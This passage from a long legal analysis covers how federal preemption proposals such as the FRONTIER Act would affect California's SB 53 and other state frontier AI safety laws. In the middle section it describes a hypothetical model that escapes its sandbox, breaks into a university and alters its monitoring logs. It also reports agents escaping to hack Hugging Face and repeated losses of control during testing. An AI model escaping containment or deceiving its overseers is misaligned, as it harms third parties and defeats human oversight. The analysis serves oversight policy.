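A purchasing clause affects only developers that want the contract. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that AI companies can't afford to give up California's market, so they will have to meet its standards. That may be true of a company that sells mainly to governments, but it is less obvious for a frontier developer with customers around the world.

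A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department suggests that some developers will risk losing a very large customer over contract terms. Newsday reported that Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its systems for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department objected and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively shut it out of certain military contracts and subcontracts. Anthropic was defending limits on how a customer could use its models, and it might agree more readily to disclose safety information. Still, the dispute is a reason to doubt that a state can get whatever it asks for.

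Public spending figures don't show how much bargaining power California has. In June 2026, the state announced an agreement that lets its agencies buy Anthropic's Claude at half price. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Governor of California, 2026) says that Claude is the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies, and that cities and counties can buy it too. But *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the state released no estimate of the cost or the savings. Without a total, nobody outside the negotiations can compare the deal with Anthropic's other business.

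The discount shows that a frontier developer will make concessions to win the state's business. California could have asked for test results and incident notices as well, perhaps in return for a smaller discount. Those requests would add little burden if the developer already has the results and notifies its large business customers. Publishing and following a framework for every model would be a much larger burden, and a contract for office software might not be worth it to the developer.

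Letting cities and counties join the agreement makes it more valuable to the developer, which gives the state more bargaining power. This carries little legal risk as long as each local government can decide whether to buy. If the state ordered every city, school and public hospital to reject developers that refused its terms, it would have more leverage, but a court would have more reason to see the policy as regulation.

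Clauses limited to the state's own deployments also depend on the state knowing what it has deployed. Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, reports that a year after reporting none, state officials found six high-risk AI-like systems in use, including some they had failed to report the year before.

Some of the state's AI will come from companies that build products on a frontier developer's model. The state's contract would then bind the seller, not the developer. To learn about a theft of the model's weights, the state would need the seller to have obtained the same disclosure promise from the developer, and a small software company may have even less bargaining power than California.

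## What federal AI proposals would displace and what they would spare

States would need the market-participant rule less if Congress expressly let them set their own purchasing terms. The leading House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would expressly let them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House referred it to two committees that day.

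The bill would turn most of the duties in the state laws into federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report on the risks of using their models internally. Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed organization to keep checking whether their safeguards were adequate. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

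Section 9 is an express preemption clause, so a court would start with its wording instead of inferring a preempted field from the rest of the bill.

### The three covered subjects

Section 9 doesn't reserve all of frontier AI safety. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- Risk transparency means a developer's disclosures, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risks or how its models did on tests for them. Disclosures about a model's capabilities, training or deployment also count if they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating those risks.
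- Outside auditing means assessment or certification of a developer's handling of catastrophic risks by anyone else. It includes requirements to get approval before training or releasing a model, if they relate to reducing those risks.
- Incident reporting means a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

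None of these definitions depends on why the state wants the information. Even if a state required developers to publish biological weapons test results only so that hospitals could compare products, the results would still come from tests for catastrophic risk. In this respect the bill is closer to the locomotive statute than to the nuclear one.

But the bill would not occupy the whole field of frontier model development. A state could probably still require developers to publish how accurately their models answer medical questions, because preemption depends on what the information is about, and those scores don't measure catastrophic risk.

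The third subject, safety and security incidents, is the broadest. The first two should cover only frontier models, even though section 9 refers to any "AI model", because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A developer could object that this reading makes the broader phrase pointless. The third subject covers any safety or security incident involving an AI model, and section 9 protects nearly everyone who builds, trains or owns one. If thieves stole the weights of a small, specialized biology model, a state couldn't newly require its developer to report the theft under an AI-specific law. The bill wouldn't require a report either, because the federal duty applies only to frontier developers.

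### How each framing would fare

The table applies section 9 to the main state duties. It assumes that the word "new" doesn't protect laws already on the books, which is uncertain.

| State duty | Likely result under section 9 | Would reframing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework or weapons test results | Preempted | No, if developers must still publish the same information |
| Basic transparency report | Probably survives | A little, by separating it from catastrophic risk |
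| Reporting incidents to a state office | Preempted | Only if the duty applies to businesses generally |
| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | Survives | Not needed |
| Safety terms in the state's own contracts | Survives | Yes, by moving a duty from a statute into a purchase |

One of section 9's four exceptions names consumer protection, but it only lets states regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", provided they don't impose substantive obligations on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A state could therefore use this exception to make a bank tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but not to make the chatbot's developer publish a safety framework.

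Frontier developers that sell access to their own models are also deployers. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A state could argue that rules for operating a public chatbot concern deployment, whoever built the model. That argument might save a rule about handling customer complaints from preemption, but a report due when a model comes out is hard to separate from the model's release.

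A general ban on deception should survive under a different exception, for generally applicable laws. The bill itself penalizes statements in transparency reports that the developer knows are false, and false information in some of the documents developers file with the under secretary. None of these rules covers advertising, so a state attorney general would have reason to use ordinary consumer law against a misleading advertisement.

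Whistleblower protection needs no exception, since none of the three subjects covers it. An employee's warning to the attorney general isn't a disclosure by the developer, and a ban on firing that employee isn't an audit or an incident report. SB 53's reporting channel is slightly more exposed to preemption because the developer must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. A developer might argue that these updates are disclosures to an "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. That reading seems strained, but the text allows it.

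California's section 1102.5 would still protect an engineer who reported that a developer had broken its framework, because the federal bill has its own framework duty. Illinois's amendment could lose much of its effect because it depends on the state's own AI law.

The emergency-planning argument would fail for reports like SB 53's, because section 9 covers reports to "any State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity". A notice to business customers isn't a report to a government, but a developer could argue that telling customers about stolen weights communicates a catastrophic risk and so falls under risk transparency. Workplace injury rules and ordinary data-breach laws would be much safer from preemption, since they apply to all kinds of businesses.

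In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports, which developers would have to file within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Developers would have to report loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights even if nobody is hurt. California's attorney general might therefore learn about more incidents under the bill than the Office of Emergency Services does under SB 53.

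The procurement exception covers laws and requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". It would remove most of the doubt that the Port of Los Angeles case left about whether a preemption clause can apply to a state's purchases. It might even protect a contract clause requiring a supplier to publish a framework for all its models, which would otherwise look like regulation.

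A careful state still wouldn't rely on the exception for that, because each exception limits only "this section". In *Geier*, the airbag case, the Supreme Court held that a savings clause didn't prevent ordinary conflict preemption. A state that refused to buy from developers that had broken federal safety rules could still lose on the reasoning of *Gould*. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers cities and counties, because it mentions purchases by "State governments" but not local ones.

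### Orders that aren't disclosures

All three covered subjects concern publishing, checking or reporting information. A state law ordering developers to encrypt model weights, or to stop training a model that passes a danger threshold, doesn't obviously fall within any of them. The second subject covers licensing and certification, but a safety standard alone doesn't require a developer to get anyone's approval.

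SB 53's duty to follow a published framework raises the same question. Section 9 would preempt the duty to publish the framework, but the duty to follow it regulates conduct. California could argue that it may still enforce a framework that federal law requires the developer to publish. Developers would reply that a state duty to follow it is part of the system for managing catastrophic risk that Congress took over.

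They could also point to the use-and-deployment exception, which is worded as if states may not regulate model development at all, but a limit on an exception doesn't itself ban anything. Their better argument would be conflict preemption. The FRONTIER Act allows some catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, and sets detailed procedures for the commerce secretary to suspend a model. A state that ordered a model shut down after the secretary had decided to leave it running might well obstruct that scheme.

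The bill makes the secretary's emergency power exclusive among federal officials but doesn't mention state officials. California's November recommendations for state safety standards and a shutdown power could therefore be easier to defend under the bill's text than SB 53's disclosure rules. That would be odd, since shutting down a model intrudes far more on a developer than requiring the developer to publish a report.

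### What counts as a "new" obligation

The whole clause depends on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. A court could read it in at least three ways.

The simplest reading is that an obligation is new if a state adopts it after Congress passes the bill. The California, New York and Illinois laws would then all survive, including the Illinois duties that don't begin until 2028, because the state enacted them in 2026. This reading gives "new" its everyday meaning and explains why Congress would include the word. But section 9 bars states from acting to "adopt or enforce" such a law. If Congress only wanted to stop future laws, "adopt" would mostly have been enough, although "enforce" could apply to a law that a state had passed in defiance of the ban.

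"New" could also mean additional to what federal law requires. States could then keep duties that match the federal ones and enforce them with their own penalties. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, SB 53's 15-day incident report would survive preemption on this reading, because a developer that met the federal deadline would already have prepared the report. But Congress has used clearer words for this meaning, such as the meat inspection statute's ban on requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones.

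A third possibility is that an obligation counts as new if an AI-specific law creates it, unlike the duties developers already owe under contract law or general negligence law. All three state laws would then lose their disclosure and incident-reporting duties.

The sponsors' explanation supports reading the clause to displace the existing state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names the California, New York and Illinois laws. Many judges would give such a summary little weight if they thought the text was clear, but this text isn't, and California would have difficulty arguing that a clause aimed at SB 53 doesn't displace it.

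The dispute matters because reframing a law could weaken a state's position. If "new" refers to time, SB 53 is safest as it stands. Moving its framework duty into a consumer statute after Congress acted would let developers argue that the duty was new. New York would face a similar risk if its AI office used its rulemaking power to add a reporting duty. A state that expected Congress to pass this wording would do better to finish any amendments first, or to leave the old text in force and pass a separate law alongside it.

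### What "generally applicable" means

Section 9 spares "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Most proposals for preempting state AI laws have a similar exception. Supporters of preemption cite it as proof that states will keep their ordinary powers. States would rely on it for nearly every version of a reframed law that is safe from preemption.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that the meaning of the phrase is far less certain than this suggests, because experts agree on very little beyond the idea that it is supposed to describe a law that doesn't single out AI. SB 53 probably doesn't qualify, since it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies. For many other laws, it is largely unclear whether a particular exception would protect them.

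Writers at Just Security, an online law journal, suggest that Congress may have borrowed the phrase from cases on religious freedom. A neutral, generally applicable law can survive a First Amendment challenge even if it burdens religious practice, but a law that singles out religious conduct faces strict scrutiny. The writers see nothing inherently wrong with a special test for AI preemption but warn that courts may interpret it in a way legislators didn't expect.

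The religion cases show how that might happen. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a Florida city's ordinances that banned the ritual killing of animals without naming the Santería religion. The Court struck them down because their exemptions left almost nobody else covered. Courts might do the same to a state law that required safety reports from "any company performing more than 10^26 operations in one computing project." The law wouldn't mention AI, but it would apply to hardly anyone except frontier developers.

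The word "target" could also make a law's purpose relevant under a clause that otherwise depends on the law's subject. A court deciding whether a software notice law targets AI developers could look at whom it covers in practice, but might also look at why the legislature passed it. If the sponsor had introduced it as a replacement for SB 53, that record would hurt the state in court, much as the legislative record hurt Vermont in the nuclear case.

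Old, broad laws would be safest from preemption, such as state deception statutes and New York's section 740, which predate frontier models and apply to all kinds of companies. Illinois's amendment to its Whistleblower Act is harder to classify because it puts a reference to the AI law inside a statute that covers every employer. Section 9 would probably spare the amendment anyway, since the amendment doesn't concern disclosure by developers, auditing or incident reporting.

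### The June draft and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, the June discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, used a different test: it would have barred, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have spared general laws, as well as rules on the deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

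Commentators disagreed about whether that clause covered the existing frontier laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it could preempt all three, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading seems safer for a state to plan around, because a duty to write thresholds and safeguards into a framework regulates development fairly directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also noted that the draft included many of the same safety provisions as the state laws.

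Consumer framing would have been more useful under the June draft than under the July bill. Under the June draft, a state could have argued that a report due when a company starts selling a model regulates the model's distribution or offering, even if the report describes weapons tests. Section 9 of the July bill rules out that argument because it names those test results directly. But the June draft would have been worse for state safety standards, because an order about how to train a model plainly regulates its development.

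The July bill also dropped the three-year limit. Under the June draft, a state could have left its law in place and waited out the three years, perhaps using general consumer and employment laws in the meantime. Section 9 has no expiry date, so a state would have more reason to invest in a permanent replacement.

Senators have discussed broader powers but have not published any text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

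The scope of that override is unknown. A clause covering every state law on catastrophic risk would resemble federal preemption of nuclear safety regulation, so framing a state law around a different purpose would help somewhat. If the clause covered every state law on AI models, little would survive besides generally applicable laws. A federal duty of care would also strengthen conflict preemption arguments, because developers could say that Congress had chosen a flexible standard and that more specific state rules interfered with it.

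### The November move toward a federal floor

On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the summary changes section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. As of November 29, nobody had released the full text.

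The same day, another bipartisan group announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A court can't interpret an outline, so neither proposal yet settles how a state law would fare.

A federal floor would make reframing unnecessary for a stricter state law. California could defend a safety standard as a safety standard, and would have reason to emphasize that aim, because the question would be whether its law protected the public better than the federal one. A state that had relabeled its law as consumer information might find it harder to show that its law was more protective.

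The outcome could depend on whether Congress told courts to compare whole statutes or each duty separately, because SB 53 is stricter than the July bill in some ways and weaker in others. Its ban on false statements covers any claim a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models, not just claims in reports and filings. But it gives developers longer to report incidents, and its list of incidents is narrower.

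The summary's reference to "more protective" laws also leaves unclear whether states could keep laws identical to the federal standard. A federal floor normally lets states keep rules that match it, but the final text would need to say so. If it didn't, New York's 72-hour incident rule could be at greater risk of preemption than a stricter 24-hour rule.

Every version of the bill is uncertain because the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold the House majority in the next Congress, which improves the prospects there for a federal floor. A House bill would still need Senate approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

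### What the White House would leave to the states

In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told his advisers to propose a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. He said the proposal should leave alone state laws on child safety, most state rules on computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchasing and use of AI. The FRONTIER Act's procurement exception therefore matches one that the president had already accepted.

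These exceptions limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress. They don't give a state a defense if the Justice Department's AI task force sues it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the order also denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws.

The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026 went further in protecting general laws. It would let states enforce generally applicable laws against AI developers, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would preserve state zoning and purchasing powers. But it would not let states regulate AI development, which it treats as an interstate matter with consequences for national security. Neither document exempts AI-specific whistleblower laws from preemption. A Just Security analysis concludes that frontier reporting laws are among the main laws the White House wants preempted.

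The child safety exception encourages a different kind of reframing, in which a state puts frontier duties and child protection in the same bill. Utah tried this in 2026 with House Bill 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required AI companies to publish plans for protecting children and for managing severe risks from frontier models, and would have protected whistleblowers. Tennessee legislators proposed a similar combination.

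In a February letter, the White House told Utah's Senate leadership that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had not passed when the session ended in March. Adding child protection evidently didn't overcome the administration's objection to the rest of the bill, even in a state that Republicans control. The letter doesn't show how the White House would have treated the child protection duties by themselves.

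Courts would divide state laws in much the same way under Section 9. Its exception for minors covers laws "specifically relating to" protecting them from harms that arise from the use of AI systems. Unlike the use-and-deployment exception, it doesn't exclude laws that regulate developers, so a state could require a developer to publish a plan for preventing its chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The exception wouldn't cover a biological weapons framework just because it appeared in the next chapter, even though an attack would also kill children.

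The administration's action against Colorado is a poor guide to what the federal proposals would displace or spare. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unequal effects on protected groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. That argument doesn't depend on federal preemption and has no obvious application to SB 53, which doesn't treat people differently by race or sex.

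### The argument over one national rule

Supporters of preemption say companies shouldn't have to follow a different safety law in every state. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes several sponsors making this case. Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan said developers needed "a single, clear national standard". Representative Scott Franklin added that the bill would spare smaller companies federal red tape.

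Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate, reported by Broadband Breakfast, depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

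Even if the estimate were right, it would be weak evidence about frontier safety laws. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on all kinds of subjects, and California's was the only one of the three frontier laws signed by the time he published his estimate. Requiring developers to report incidents to California within 15 days probably has little effect on whether a hospital adopts an AI tool.

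The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the three states followed one template. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* favors a national standard but urges states to keep aligning on the elements that California, New York and Illinois share. So far, the laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and the offices that receive reports. Developers have more reason to worry about future requirements, since New York's office can add duties by rule and California is considering much stricter duties.

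Defenders of state law mostly accept that Congress should set national rules, but they want states to be able to exceed them. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to set "a strong floor" and not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). The groups also asked for mandatory government safety standards and independent audits, arguing that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary promises.

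Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, objected more sharply to the June draft, saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed that draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

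The July bill addresses part of this criticism. It would require yearly audits, which California and New York don't, and would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a continuing violation. State attorneys general who opted in could sue under the federal rules even if the federal agency did nothing. That is an important improvement on *Napier*, where the states could only petition the federal commission.

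States would still depend on federal decisions. State attorneys general couldn't sue a developer over violations already covered by a pending federal suit, and if they sued first, a later federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. A weak federal settlement could end the matter for the states too. The FRONTIER Act would also let the under secretary raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If models with dangerous capabilities became cheaper to train, neither the under secretary nor a state could easily extend the disclosure duties to smaller developers.

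The value of uniformity also depends on the standard Congress adopts, and some of the proposals are much weaker than the July bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes a leaked draft that the developer Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In his view, the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A state that gave up its law in the hope of strong federal rules might not get them.

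## What the rewritten laws would still do

A state that didn't want to rely on Congress would have to decide how much of its law was worth saving by reframing it. That depends first on whether the state changes the law's text or only its stated purpose.

### A new reason for the same text

Suppose Congress reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government, and California argued in court that SB 53 is about informing customers and the public. If the court agreed, nothing would change at the companies. Large developers would still have to follow their frameworks, and the Office of Emergency Services would still receive incident reports. The same would be true if California rewrote the act's findings and left the duties alone.

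A state that changed only the stated purpose of its law would still receive the same information, and California would presumably try this first. But it may not work, because a judge can still read "catastrophic risk" in most of the duties.

Reframing SB 53 as a consumer law could slightly narrow its vaguer duties. The California Legislature told courts to construe the law liberally "to effectuate its purposes". If a court had accepted that the purpose was informing customers, a developer could later argue that those duties require only what customers need. For example, a developer's framework must describe how it manages risk from using its models internally. SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail to give, and customers probably need very little.

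Rewriting the duties is different, because it changes what companies must do and who finds out.

### The five main duties, rewritten

For each of SB 53's main duties, the table gives the version that would be easiest to defend without a safety aim. The assumption is that Congress has barred states from regulating catastrophic risk but left generally applicable state laws in force.

| SB 53 duty | Most defensible non-safety version | Who would get the information | What would trigger it | Main loss |
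|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | General deception and contract law, applied to any safety promises the developer makes | Anyone who reads the promises | The developer makes a promise, then breaks it or misleads customers about it | The duty to have a framework, cover ten topics and explain changes |
| Transparency report | A short product report on facts the developer already has, plus test results under the state's own contracts | Customers and the public; for test results, the agency buying the model | Sale of a model, or a state purchase | Public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
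| Internal-use risk summary | None; an employee's report under a general whistleblower law comes closest | Whomever the employee tells, such as the attorney general | An employee decides to speak | Regular reports on models that outsiders can't see |
| Incident report | A rule that any software company must tell business customers about serious security failures | Affected customers, with a copy to the attorney general | A failure materially affects a product that customers use | Most incidents involving unreleased models |
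| Whistleblower rights | A general law protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers at any employer | The attorney general, another agency or a supervisor | An employee reasonably believes the danger exists | The anonymous reporting channel and quarterly reports to directors |

The rewrite would improve on SB 53 in two ways. The customer notice could cover a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt, and the general whistleblower law would protect far more employees.

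The triggers change more than might be clear from the table. SB 53 requires some information on a schedule or at every release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Most of the rewritten duties would apply only after a purchase, a product failure or an employee's decision to speak, so the state would mainly learn about problems someone had already noticed.

The information would also be scattered. A hospital might learn of a security failure, a state department might have one model's test results, and the attorney general might have an engineer's complaint, but nobody could compare them. That would be a real drawback if Ziosi and colleagues are right that SB 53 is meant to build up evidence for later policy. In a related point about the existing laws, Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the decisions it informs.

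### A model that escapes before release

Suppose a large frontier developer in California uses an unreleased model to write code for its own research. The model finds a flaw in the software that keeps it off the internet, breaks into a university's computers with a stolen password and stores files there. It also alters the logs the company uses to monitor it. An engineer on the company's risk team notices four days later. Nobody is hurt, the university's machines held no personal information, and the company has never sold access to the model.

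SB 53 as written would apply to this escape, but less firmly than one might expect:

- The transparency report isn't due, because the company hasn't made the model available to anyone else.
- The framework applies, since it must cover internal use. If the company had promised to check its logs every day and hadn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty, provided he found out.
- The incident report might be due. Altering the logs looks like deception of the developer, and the model was doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception wouldn't apply. But the company would first have to conclude that the escape showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it would have an incentive to conclude otherwise.
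- The internal-use summary might mention the escape, perhaps three months later.
- The engineer could tell the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger resulted from a catastrophic risk or that the company had broken the transparency rules.

The state might not learn much even from a report that the company did file. The form calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. It has no question about how the model got out or how long the company took to notice.

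SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that if doing an assessment creates the duty to report, a company has reason to skip assessments or do them less carefully. The framework duty partly offsets this incentive, because the company must explain how it assesses internal use and then do what it said.

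Under the rewritten law, most of these routes no longer exist. The company doesn't have to file a product report because it isn't selling the model, and it doesn't have to notify customers unless the same flaw affects something it sells. A state department that buys the company's older model has no contract covering this one. Nobody has to tell the university, because it isn't a customer, although SB 53 wouldn't require the company to tell it either.

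Consumer and procurement rules depend on a transaction, and a model used only inside a company may never be part of one. A whistleblower law could still apply, because it depends only on employment. Under a general law covering substantial and specific dangers, the engineer could go to the attorney general the day she found the altered logs. The company might reply that a few files on a university server endangered nobody, but the logs would be fairly specific evidence of what the model could do elsewhere.

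But the whistleblower law only protects her if she speaks, and it doesn't require her to. If she stayed quiet to protect her career, the state would hear nothing. SB 53 requires the company to report incidents whatever she decides, so losing that requirement would matter if she stayed quiet and the escape met the law's definition of an incident.

The Hugging Face breach would not have triggered a report in any of the three states, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). The public found out because the victim noticed. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker, then announced it publicly on July 16, 2026. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. If the models had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, the public might have learned about it much later.

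### What is known of SB 53's first year

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026, but there is little public record of its effects, partly because of how the legislature wrote it.

Large developers must publish their frameworks on their own websites but don't have to file them with the state, so the law creates no official list. It is also hard to tell how much the duty has changed developers' behavior, because the major ones had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, according to the act's findings. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* likewise describes much of the act as codifying what large companies already claimed to do, and notes that Anthropic said so when it endorsed the bill.

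The clearest addition was that a company could now be fined for ignoring its framework. An early dispute tested this in February. *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), from the little-known website Intelligibberish, quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode accusing OpenAI of releasing a model without following its framework. According to Calvin, OpenAI's answer seemed to be that its criteria were ambiguous. California does not appear to have sought a penalty over the release. If ambiguity is a good defense even when a statute requires a company to follow its framework, it would be at least as good in an ordinary deception suit.

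Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual anonymized summary until 2027. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is due then too. The internal-use summaries are even more secret, since only staff with a specific need may see them and neither annual report has to cover them.

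It is therefore impossible to say whether the internal-use summaries have been useful. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they could become a formality, since large developers must file them on schedule even when nothing has changed. That could happen, but even a routine filing that reports no change gives the state a statement it can later compare with what the company knew.

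The most visible enforcement has come from outside SB 53. After the Hugging Face breach, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the breach days later from Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking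 risks* that Attorney General Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices. No court has ruled on these claims.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no SB 53 report has made public. The state got it through an investigation, and Bonta says OpenAI has still refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and some may have appeared in confidential filings. But if SB 53 had been a good source of information about internal models, the attorney general would probably have had less need to ask OpenAI about them.

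### What the lawsuit suggests about general law

The case suggests that consumer law can sometimes reach an unreleased model. California could bring a deception claim about OpenAI's internal testing because the company had talked publicly about it. A state would have a much weaker basis for such a claim against a developer that had said nothing about how it contained its models. The state also needs to know that something went wrong, and here Hugging Face had supplied that information.

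Some claims in the suit would be safer than others if Congress occupied the field. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Vinyas (2026) divides the complaint into three kinds of claim under the Unfair Competition Law: deception, creating a public nuisance, and unfair conduct such as developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The deception claim resembles an ordinary consumer case. The safeguards claim would require a court to decide how carefully a company should develop its models, which is close to what a federal safety agency would do. A developer could argue that the state was regulating model safety through a lawsuit, and the Supreme Court has accepted a similar argument about locomotive parts.

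Private groups have pushed the same statute further. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, requests a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It relies on incidents involving AI agents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The Unfair Competition Law is very general, but a plaintiff can use it to seek a specific safety rule, and a court might find that federal law preempts that use but not the statute itself.

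### Which losses matter most

The first-year record suggests that losing the current incident-reporting duty would matter less than it appears to. An official said that the year's best-known escape fell below the reporting threshold, and nobody can yet show what the other reports, if any, contained.

The power to fix the duty would be a greater loss. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader 2024 bill, SB 1047, and sign this narrower law instead. Newsom has since asked for recommendations on a broader incident definition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. California could broaden the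 definition in a safety law with one sentence, by dropping the requirement that someone be hurt. It couldn't broaden a customer notice law this way, because extending that law to models with no customers would turn it back into a safety law.

Losing the duty to publish a safety framework seems likely to do the most damage over time, even though companies had frameworks before the law required them. SB 53 sets no safety standards of its own, so the state would lose only developers' explanations of their safety practices, but deception suits and some whistleblower claims depend on those explanations. Without the duty, a developer could make the framework on its website a little vaguer at each revision, and no single change would be large enough to attract attention.

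The internal-use summary is harder to rank. It has no real substitute, and if the figure of 80 is even roughly right, much of the trouble happens during internal testing. But there is no public evidence that anyone has learned of a risk from the summaries. A state might reasonably fight hardest for the duty in principle while admitting that the present version could prove to be of little use.

The loss of public risk summaries at release seems less serious in the short run, because SB 53 lets developers include them in the model cards or system cards that many already publish with new models. Without the requirement, though, a company could leave out an unfavorable result, and customers could not easily tell.

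Whistleblower protection is the one duty that rewriting could strengthen. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A general whistleblower law would undo much of that narrowing. It would also protect employees who send tips, which may be the state's main source of information. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, employees' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since adopted laws setting standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But a federal safety statute would probably take over audits, which would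 make the tips even more important.

### Whether reframing hides the real purpose

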